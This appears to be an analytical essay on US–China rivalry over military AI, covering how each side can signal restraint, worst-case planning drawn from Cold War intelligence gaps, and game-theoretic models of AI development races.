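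Voters may not impose the penalty either. Yoder reports experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or didn't punish them at all. Patell and Guest cite a more encouraging survey experiment from 2025, but they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited.

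They therefore propose combining many weaker measures. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and give Congress more say before a first strike. They think each would probably be inadequate on its own. Some could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced strict rules for AI-designed weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were about to appear.

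Patell and Guest accept that reassurance would probably be incomplete if a rival were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Their more ambitious mechanisms, such as weapons that physically cannot fire first, would need new technology and political concessions that they think Washington is very unlikely to make today. They argue that governments should compare restraint with other strategies, not that it is the best one.

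Patell and Guest contrast their view with a 2025 claim by Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. They object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. In the extreme case, though, their model largely supports Hendrycks and Khoja, because an aggressive state could accept the losses from copying almost any signal. The claim is much weaker for the military AI of 2026. Neither the United States nor China can use drones or hacking tools to escape nuclear retaliation, so both still have a lot to lose from a broken promise. Patell and Guest add that a rival with real doubts about American plans or capabilities would need less reassurance.

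### The signals between Washington and Beijing

For each signal the two governments have sent or might send, an analyst can ask what a deceiver would lose by sending it and how easily the sender could take it back.

| Signal | What a deceiver would lose | Can the sender reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summit pledge | Very little, unless the terms are public and precise | Yes, often by reinterpreting it |
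| Human control of military AI | Very little, since there is no agreed text | Yes, perhaps with a hidden change to software |
| Published doctrine | Some efficiency, if its forces train under different rules | Yes, though the revision may be visible |
| Published weights | Its lead in whatever it publishes | No, but it can keep a better model private |
| Invited observers | Its secret, if the observers choose where to look | Yes, but expelling them is visible |
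| Forgone computing capacity | The ability to train or run models on a large scale, unless it has hidden chips | Idle chips can restart at once; chips in another state's hands are harder to recover |
| Public pause | Time, unless work continues in secret | Yes, at once |

The pledge on human control is weak evidence of peaceful intent. The Straits Times reported Bessent as saying it would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy, so neither had to compete less to make it. Armed forces also have their own reasons for keeping people in charge of their weapons. Even a hostile state might keep the pledge in peacetime and drop it when war began.

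The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi had also called for AI to stay under human control when he visited the White House in September. Patell and Guest think a government that keeps stressing the same goal gives its rivals some evidence, though noisy. American statements have been less consistent. VOA reported that at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Frudd quotes him as saying soon afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

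American spending on military AI is probably a better guide than either remark. On 30 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. The plan is compatible with the pledge, because a person could still approve every operation. But it commits money and careers to autonomous weapons, which the pledge does not do for human control.

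A law would bind the United States more firmly. Frudd mentions two bills on human judgement and accountability in military AI that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026. Congress had passed neither. Had they passed, a president who wanted to abandon human control would have had to change the law or risk being caught breaking it. The wording would matter a great deal. Patell and Guest point to an earlier war powers bill that covered combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might fall outside such a bill, because it could involve no service members and be over in an hour. China would find it harder to send this kind of signal, because its legislature does not act independently of the Communist Party.

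Published doctrine is somewhat better evidence than a summit pledge, because armies train and buy equipment according to their rules. But it is only evidence about what it covers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not extend to software that recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the spread of modern AI into many such military tasks is now a more urgent problem than full autonomy. The United States could therefore follow its doctrine perfectly, and a rival would still not know about the uses that matter most.

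Publishing weights is a weak signal of peaceful intent, even though it is irreversible, because a deceiver can keep its best model back while its companies gain users and influence abroad. Suppose, again for illustration, that 50 per cent of peaceful states and 45 per cent of hostile ones would let their companies publish. Seeing a state do so would raise the estimated probability that it is peaceful from 40 per cent to 43. Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake, which a sender can hardly produce unless they are true. A published model meets that standard as proof of skill but not of peaceful intent.

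A decision to stop publishing is just as ambiguous. If China's proposed export ban keeps its best hacking models at home, Washington could see this as a responsible effort to keep dangerous tools from criminals or as an attempt to save them for the Chinese army. Each government could easily pick the interpretation it already believed.

Inviting observers is a more promising signal, because a state with nothing to hide loses much less by it than one that is cheating. This advantage disappears if the host chooses what the observers see, since a government with a secret data centre can safely offer a tour of a different one. A refusal does not prove cheating, because observers may also learn an honest host's military or commercial secrets.

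Giving up chips hurts a state that wants economic growth as well as one that wants military dominance, and it reassures a rival only if there is no large hidden stock. Patell and Guest suggest a form of escrow, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control. The United States would lose little by keeping its promise not to attack, since it could use the chips remotely for ordinary work. It would lose a great deal if it attacked, because the host could then seize or destroy them.

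This idea has obvious problems. The chips would have to be valuable enough to deter an attack but not so valuable that no government would agree to hand them over, and a powerful enough state might retake them by force. China already has a little of this exposure without having chosen it, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad and the owners could cut off their access. This gives other governments some leverage over China, but it is poor evidence of Chinese intentions because it came about for commercial reasons.

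A developer that publicly pauses loses time in a race. The leader loses most, since a state that is behind might welcome a pause and use it to catch up. Z.ai's two-week safety delay before publishing GLM-5.3 was a small sacrifice, because the company could keep improving the model in the meantime. A pause would be stronger evidence of peaceful intent if outsiders could see that the chips were idle, or if it lasted long enough for the developer to lose its place in the market.

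### What cheap talk can still do

Diplomacy can still help when both governments already want to avoid a war caused by a runaway agent, because they need to agree on whom to call and what to say, and neither gains by lying about it. CSET notes that the United States benefited from the direct line to Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hotline did not require either side to trust the other's wider aims.

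Regular talks also let each government find out whether its assurances are working. Patell and Guest warn that a state might otherwise discover too late that its rival never believed it. Talks also help when leadership changes, because a new president can confirm or disown a predecessor's promise. RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects leaders to need such contacts more often as AI speeds up decisions, since an assurance could quickly go out of date.

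Talks can reveal a state's priorities even when the two sides openly disagree. Yoder describes a model by Robert Trager in which a state bargains over two issues. If the state admits that one issue matters less to it, it becomes less likely to win on that issue, so its rival has reason to believe that the other matters more. In the 1960s the United States made its commitment to Berlin more credible by acknowledging that it would not fight over Czechoslovakia. In the AI talks, a government that insisted on rules for nuclear command but gave up a rule on cyberattacks would give its rival similar information.

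Words can also define what counts as a breach. Neither government would give up much by choosing in writing between Bessent's broad and narrow versions of the Shenzhen pledge. A government that meant to cheat might sign as readily as an honest one, so an analyst would learn little from the signature. But if an army later launched a major operation with no human involved, the rival government could show allies and neutral states the sentence that army had broken. For now, Beijing could reply that it never published a promise about military operations.

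## How uncertainty becomes worst-case planning

A government has to set its military budget even when its rival's promises are vague and its estimates of the rival's computing power differ by a factor of ten. Many officials respond with worst-case planning, which means acting as if the most threatening reading of the evidence were true. They do this to avoid being unprepared, but the rival also sees the preparations and may not be able to tell whether they are defensive.

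### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this problem, known as the security dilemma, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He points out that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. States seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade. Other countries therefore had reason to fear the British navy even if Britain had no wish to attack them.

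The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't notice it. A government that assumes everyone knows its weapons are defensive will treat any objection to them as a sign of guilt. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that any country which felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a Soviet leader who feared NATO could not say so without seeming to confirm that he was planning a war.

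Jervis also cites a British memorandum from 1903 about a railway towards Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer, W. G. Nicholson, compared what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia built one, and if both did, but he never considered the case in which neither did. He concluded that Britain should build.

### How much trust restraint needs

Jervis explains the problem with a story about hunters. If they all cooperate, they catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but he will stay only if he expects the others to stay. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

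Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing to build military AI. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state, and the other state's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival restrains with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the state thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to restrain. The illustrative summit pledge left the chance of compliance at 41 per cent, which is too low to justify restraint, but the costly step raised it to 80 per cent, which is high enough.

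A worst-case planner sets p to zero, which means assuming that the other state will race. Racing is then worth 2 and restraint is worth 0, so the planner races, even though both states would get 4 if they held back. If each government knows that the other plans this way, each is right to expect the other to race.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner could dictate terms to the loser. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every value of p. Even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot solve it. The two states would have to change the payoffs, for instance by agreeing on a penalty for racing, or expect to deal with each other so often that cheating once would not be worthwhile.

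The payoff for restraining alone also matters. If it were 1 instead of 0 in the original game, the state would need to be only 50 per cent confident that its rival would restrain. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is what most strongly drives the security dilemma, because a state that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had that time. The programme's supporters replied that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

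### From a wide estimate to a race

Planners usually treat underestimating a rival as worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate may lose them a war, while an overestimate wastes money. Suppose analysts think a rival has between 100,000 and 500,000 advanced chips, with every number in that range equally likely, and planners consider an underestimate four times as bad as an overestimate of the same size. They minimise their expected loss by planning for 420,000 chips, the number that has an 80 per cent chance of being high enough, although the middle of the range is 300,000.

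If better intelligence narrowed the range to between 250,000 and 350,000 chips, the planning figure would fall to 330,000, even though the central estimate would stay the same. The first planning figure was 90,000 chips higher only because the uncertainty was greater.

Suppose both sides actually have 300,000 chips, and each builds up to its planning figure. Each then sees that the other has grown and makes a new estimate, with a range as wide in proportion as before. Both stocks grow by 40 per cent a round and reach about 823,000 chips after three rounds, even though each side only wanted to keep up. With the narrower range, they would reach about 399,000. These numbers are illustrative, and real governments have other things to spend money on. An analyst who predicted the rival's growth in the first round would seem to have been right, and would have little reason to suspect that the forecast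 helped cause that growth.

The planners' caution is a mistake because the rival reacts to it. It would be reasonable if the rival's forces were fixed, like the height of a flood. Jervis observes that leaders who overlook the rival's reaction think more weapons only cost money, so they buy more whenever they are in doubt.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

At a 1955 air display near Moscow, the Soviet Union flew about ten of its new long-range bombers, which NATO called Bisons. They circled the reviewing stand in different formations, so that they looked like at least 20. The CIA history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that Western observers could then assume the Soviets had up to 40, since some aircraft are always out of service. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the display greatly strengthened the push to build more American bombers.

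In March 1956 US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bison and 300 Bear heavy bombers in service by mid-1959. The analysts admitted that they had too little intelligence to estimate the planned size of the force with much confidence. They relied partly on their judgement that Soviet leaders would want to be able to destroy American nuclear forces, would need aircraft to do it until missiles were ready, and would therefore build many long-range bombers.

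The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bison bombers and kept about 100 Bears in its long-range force. In July 1956 American U-2 spy planes photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. But the photographs could not rule out aircraft elsewhere, and the CIA's history dates the overestimates of production to the end of 1957.

The next scare was about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were mass-producing them. An internal study by the CIA (1975) found that analysts had accepted this claim as fact in two papers in early 1959. Howard Stoertz, a former CIA analyst, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that by late 1959 long pauses in Soviet missile testing had convinced him and his colleagues that there was no crash programme. But the agencies then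 disagreed about how fast the Soviet programme would proceed.

Their forecasts are in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an August 1960 intelligence estimate that the State Department later published. The analysts had no direct evidence of the production rate and had not positively identified any launch site outside the test range, so they inferred the likely programme partly from Soviet strategy and manufacturing habits. For mid-1963, the CIA's director favoured a forecast of 400 launchers, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record the agencies' forecasts for mid-1961.

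| Soviet weapons | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, mid-1959 | 700 | 135, including tankers, in mid-1960 |
| ICBMs ready on launchers, mid-1961 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) | 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961 |
| ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 200 (Army and Navy), 400 (CIA), 700 (Air Force) | 105 to 120 in October 1963 |

The Air Force, which would operate most of the American bombers and long-range missiles, made the highest forecasts. The services that competed with it for money made the lowest forecasts, but even those were too high.

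The Army's intelligence chief objected in 1960 that much of the evidence was negative, and that treating it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He doubted that Soviet missile units were properly operational by January 1960, but he still thought it prudent to assume this worst case "for planning purposes".

American reconnaissance satellites began returning film in August 1960. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where Soviet long-range missiles were most likely to be, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records a "sharp downward revision" in their estimate. They now thought the Soviet Union had decided to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first missiles while it developed a better one. The same evidence confirmed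 that it had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe.

The correction did not end the American build-up, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Fear of Soviet missiles was only one reason for the build-up, but it gave Soviet planners a real reason to be afraid. Fear alone probably does not explain the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Jervis writes that the crisis seems at first glance to have come from American errors about Soviet missiles and exaggerated Soviet fears, but newer research suggests that Khrushchev also wanted the missiles in Cuba to put pressure on West Berlin.

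### When the alarming reading was right

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. It had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work went on in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some respected Western scientists found plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described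 the programme. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

An analyst who had learned from the missile gap to discount alarming reports would have been badly wrong about germ weapons. Bombers and missiles need runways and launch sites, so photographs could eventually settle the argument about them. American analysts already expected in the 1956 estimate that most germ weapons would have to come straight from production facilities, because large quantities would not keep for long. Satellite photographs would therefore show few stockpiles, and the factories could pass for civilian ones. A secret military model running in a commercial data centre would present much the same problem.

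Worst-case reasoning may have helped to keep the Soviet biological weapons programme going. The United States had given up its own in 1969. Ken Alibek, a leading figure in Biopreparat who later moved to America, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed this was a cover for continued work. Neither they nor the Americans who suspected Soviet cheating could check their suspicions, though only the Americans' were correct.

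### Fear in American and Chinese AI policy

American officials often talk about AI in terms similar to those the hydrogen bomb's supporters used. Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead is one example, and *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes several more. Vice-President JD Vance worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people want. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, warned that a country behind on AI would be behind everywhere. None of them said how large the American lead was or what evidence would justify slowing down.

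US government tests have put leading Chinese open models about six to eight months behind leading US models. A wider gap would not necessarily reassure officials, because they can argue for speed either to protect a large lead or to stop China from closing a small one. Some policies, such as the November 2026 restrictions on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, do respond to particular evidence.

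Chinese officials have expressed a fear of being left behind. China's State Council called AI a new focus of international competition in its 2017 plan for the technology. The government warned in its 2019 defence white paper that the armed forces risked technological surprise and a growing gap with the most advanced militaries. Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that China must face up to its shortcomings in AI and redouble its efforts, and called for self-reliance in advanced chips. Chinese commentary on the 2026 talks was calmer, and the Yuyuan Tantian account, for instance, concentrated on definitions and reporting rules.

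Each side's precautions can seem to confirm the other's fears. Washington restricts chip exports to China because it fears Chinese military AI, Beijing then spends more on making its own chips, and American officials can cite that spending as proof of Chinese ambition. This account is plausible, but it leaves out that China had already made chip production a national priority in its 2015 industrial plan, seven years before the main American controls. The controls can at most have strengthened an existing aim.

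Public statements are also weak evidence of what leaders believe. American politicians and lobbyists have used the race with China to argue against regulating AI companies, and some of them would oppose regulation anyway. Jervis warned in his 2001 article that behaviour alone rarely shows whether a state is acting from fear or from hope of gain, and that historians need the archives to tell. The archives on AI policy will probably stay closed for decades.

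James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks AI that can do most human mental work is very unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, replies in effect that leaders may attack first if they believe a rival is about to gain that ability, even if they are wrong.

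### Ambition, profit and the missing finishing line

Fear may not be the main cause of the race. In a true security dilemma, both sides would accept the existing balance if they felt safe. Jervis eventually concluded that the Cold War did not fit this description well, because it was rooted in a clash between two social systems. He thought the nuclear arms competition after the mid-1960s fit better, since "nightmares of inferiority" drove both governments, rather than hopes of gain.

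American AI policy has elements of both. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan gives "global dominance" as its goal, which goes well beyond safety from China. Companies also compete for customers, regardless of what governments fear. Miles Brundage notes in the 2025 collection that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each said they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. A perfectly credible Chinese promise of restraint would not remove that pressure. In the game, a state that wants dominance values racing alone at 5, so we can test the fear explanation by asking whether a state would keep racing if it were sure its rival had stopped.

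Arbel and Tokson argue that winning the AI race is worth less than officials think because the race has no finish line. Ideas in AI spread quickly, and a leader's success shows its competitors what to copy. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson also think talk of a race helps create one, because each side sees the other's spending as a sign of hostile intent.

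If they are right, racing alone is worth less than 5, and restraining alone may be less damaging too, since a state that falls behind can catch up by copying. They acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips. An AI that could improve itself might also give its owner a lasting lead. They doubt this because chips and electricity would still limit progress, but a worst-case planner will assume their forecast is wrong.

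Another objection is that stopping may be in a state's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing increases a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 per cent risk that the winner loses control of its AI, which would harm both states. The paper calls this harm C, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.

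If the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when

C ≥ (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) ÷ 0.3 − 1,

where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With σ at 0.2, one of the values Roussel and colleagues plot, the threshold is about 0.76. Below it, both states race. Above about 2.2, each does best to pause even if the other races. Between the two thresholds, the states are in an assurance game, where joint pausing and joint racing are both stable and the outcome depends on trust. Verification would be most useful in this middle range.

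The model shows that racing is not always the selfish choice, but it gives little indication of where real states stand. It treats C as a known number that both states share, while in practice each government acts on its own belief about the danger. As evidence that concern is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, open letters and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since cancelled. Their paper, which is not yet peer-reviewed, also covers only superintelligence. The drones and hacking tools that armies already want carry a smaller shared risk, so the case for pausing them is weaker.

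### Keeping worst-case planning in check

Analysts can give a range and explain what each end assumes. In September 1961 they forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963. The low figure assumed that about eight missile complexes would be under construction by the end of 1961, and the high figure assumed twelve complexes and faster building. The later estimate of 105 to 120 fell inside that range. But the 1960 forecasts ranged from 200 to 700, and the true number was lower than all of them. A range based on shared assumptions can be wide and still miss the true number. Planners may also pick the top of the range, so they should have to say how the rival would probably respond if they did.

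A second team can challenge those assumptions. In 1960 the Army and Navy were closer to the truth than the Air Force, and the published estimate included their objections. But officials can choose a second team that will give the answer they want. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, reassess Soviet forces. The panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, and suggested that one might already be in service unnoticed. It would be fairer to have one team argue that the rival is cheating and another argue that it is afraid, and to make both say in advance what evidence would prove them wrong.

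Governments can also tie spending to that evidence. The 1961 analysts judged that the Soviet Union could add 100 or more launchers a year from about 1963 only if it began a large construction programme within the next year, and that the United States would probably detect the construction. Washington could have planned a larger force and paid for it only after seeing signs of construction. An illustrative rule for AI might be to fund more military computing only if analysts confirmed a new Chinese data centre above 100 megawatts with military users, and to cancel the request if they found none within a year.

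Such a rule works only if the evidence would appear in time, and in the Soviet biological weapons case conclusive evidence took well over a decade to appear. Where evidence is likely to come too late, a government can prepare in ways that threaten nobody. Spare equipment, patched software and manual controls for power grids would limit the damage from a rival's secret hacking model but are of little use in an attack. In the assurance game, these preparations would leave the government better off if it restrained itself and its rival did not, so it could choose restraint with less confidence in its rival.

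## When knowing more about a rival slows a race and when it speeds it

Better intelligence can calm a government that plans for the worst, as it did in the example where a narrower estimate of a rival's chips led to a smaller build-up. But it can also speed up a race, because a government that discovers its rival is only weeks behind may decide it no longer has time to be careful. Several mathematical models of technology races help show when each effect dominates and which kinds of information produce it. The models are far simpler than any real rivalry, and their numbers are not forecasts.

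All of them look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own.

### A race in which everyone knows who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

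The teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time. If they all know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. Suppose enmity is 0.8. A leader with a small lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.125, so the chance of disaster is 87.5 per cent. With a large lead of 0.6, it chooses 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25 per cent. A leader that is 0.8 or more ahead takes every precaution.

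The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the second team gains nothing by overtaking it. With the small lead, the second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.025, so winning would be worth 0.025 to it. Losing is worth the same (0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025). If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with a case where each team knows only its own capability, and one where teams know nobody's, not even their own. The table applies their formulas to two teams. A higher μ means winning depends more on capability and less on cutting corners.

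| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, e = 1 and μ = 2 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 and μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Its own capability | 33 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Both capabilities | 42 per cent | 42 per cent |

A race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that cuts its safety slightly can't tell whether the cut will affect who wins. The cut helps the team only if the scores are almost level, but it adds to the danger every time the team wins.

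When each team knows only its own capability, only the weak ones take risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, even if both are very strong. As μ rises, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that two are close, so knowing a rival's capability raises the danger in the first column. In the second column, capability matters less and the teams are less hostile, so sharing the information lowers the danger.

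Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to guard their knowledge otherwise. They accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Their safest case, in which teams don't know even their own capability, is of little practical use because a government with its own AI laboratories already knows roughly how good they are.

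Lower enmity makes a race safer, whatever the teams know. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same model to study companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner gives away half, and each company thinks the money given away is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.8 then has the effect of one of 0.5, and a leader with a lead of 0.1 raises its safety level from 0.125 to 0.2. They find that companies often have more reason to make such a promise once they know each other's capabilities, so information that makes a race more dangerous can also make an agreement more attractive. States would find this harder to do, because a military advantage is harder to give away than profit.

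### When luck can decide the race

In practice the team with the best score doesn't always win, because research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model and make the players two states developing a dangerous military technology. If d is a state's lead in performance (capability minus safety, as before), its probability of winning is

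1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 60 per cent of the time if m is 2, 77 per cent if m is 6, and 98 per cent if m is 20.

In this model, revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, because the one behind sees little point in taking risks, but it makes them cut precautions to get ahead if they learn they are nearly level. In the main case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the first effect is stronger when m is below 6, so a race in which both capabilities are public is safer than one in which each state knows only its own. Above 6, the public race is more dangerous. A race in which neither state knows any capability, including its own, is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own.

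The more luck affects who wins, the stronger the case for disclosure, because two states that know they are level gain less by cutting corners. Each would be accepting a greater risk of disaster for only a slightly better chance of winning. If luck matters little, a small sacrifice of safety could decide the winner.

Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was feasible, and secrecy and spending grew. In 1945 the United States carried out the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is most useful early, while progress is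 uncertain, and can be harmful near the end. If extra computing power now reliably produces better AI models, AI is already a fairly decisive race, and the case for revealing capabilities is weaker than it would be if progress still depended mainly on unpredictable ideas.

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, it showed publicly that it was slightly ahead in space, and the United States rushed to catch up. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own. Many countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the fourth case, the missile gap, they suggest that reliable Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American build-up.

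These cases illustrate the model but do little to test it, since other explanations fit them too. The model is about who gets a technology first, so the missile case fits it awkwardly, because the United States kept building missiles after the technology worked.

In an extension of the model that seems closer to AI, the risk depends on both states' precautions, not just the winner's, as it would if both ran dangerous tests during the race. The race then becomes more dangerous whatever the states know, because a state that takes precautions slows only itself but shares the added safety with its rival.

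### When the state behind will gamble

In the two models so far, each player chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that choose repeatedly. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands well enough to use more safely. Each state's knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

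A simple calculation, which leaves out the option of waiting, shows why enmity matters so much. Suppose the leader is about to deploy safely, which is worth 1 − e to the state behind, where e is the level of enmity. If the state behind deploys first, using a version with a probability q of causing a disaster, its expected value is 1 − q. It gains by cutting corners only if q is less than e. At an enmity of 0.3, it would accept up to a 30 per cent risk of disaster, and at 0.9, up to 90 per cent.

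A weak state may have no chance of winning even if it takes a very large risk, so it waits. A moderately hostile state also waits unless it catches up with the leader. Stafford and colleagues find that the state most tempted to gamble is highly hostile and not far behind. They compare it to a runner who can't win fairly but could win by taking a short cut. If such a state catches up, the danger falls because it no longer has to gamble. If hostility is moderate or the state was far behind, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

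This complicates the advice to reveal large gaps. A rival may give up if it learns it is hopelessly behind, but a hostile rival that learns it is moderately behind may take more risks than if it believed it was level. In this model, better safety technology can also increase the risk, because a state may respond by deploying a version it would previously have considered too dangerous. Beyond a certain point, further safety improvements always reduce the risk.

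### Watching a rival stop

The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both said in January 2026 that they would prefer to slow down if their competitors did too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models this problem with two companies that keep improving a technology until each stops for good. A company's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While either company is still developing, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have.

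If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, neither goes past the point beyond which further progress is not worth the danger. This is because the first to stop can count on the other to notice and stop too.

News of a stop may take time to arrive, however. In the worked example in *Racing to Ruin*, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if news arrives at an average rate below

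rα ÷ (λ − α + β),

where r is the rate at which the companies discount future profits, λ is the risk of disaster per unit of time, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the result is 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 units of time. That is a very long delay, because two racing companies can expect a disaster after only one unit. In this example, companies that are sure of each other's good sense can manage with slow news.

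They need faster news, or more trust, if each suspects that the other might never stop under any circumstances. The outcome then depends on how likely each thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- With low trust, both companies race until disaster strikes, in every equilibrium.
- With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.
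- With high trust, stopping immediately is still an equilibrium, and there is a ceiling on the probability that two rational companies race forever. Doubling the odds that a rival is rational cuts this ceiling to a quarter.

With the same numbers and an average delay of two units, trust is low if each company thinks there is less than about a 9 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and high if it thinks the chance is above about 17 per cent. The assurance game in the previous section required much more confidence, about 67 per cent, because joint restraint was worth only twice as much as joint racing in that game, compared with 8.5 times as much here.

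Faster detection does not always help. Suppose each company gives its rival about an 8 per cent chance of being rational. If detection takes three units of time on average, the companies can both stop at an agreed moment. If it takes one unit, they race in every equilibrium. If it takes half a unit, stopping becomes possible again.

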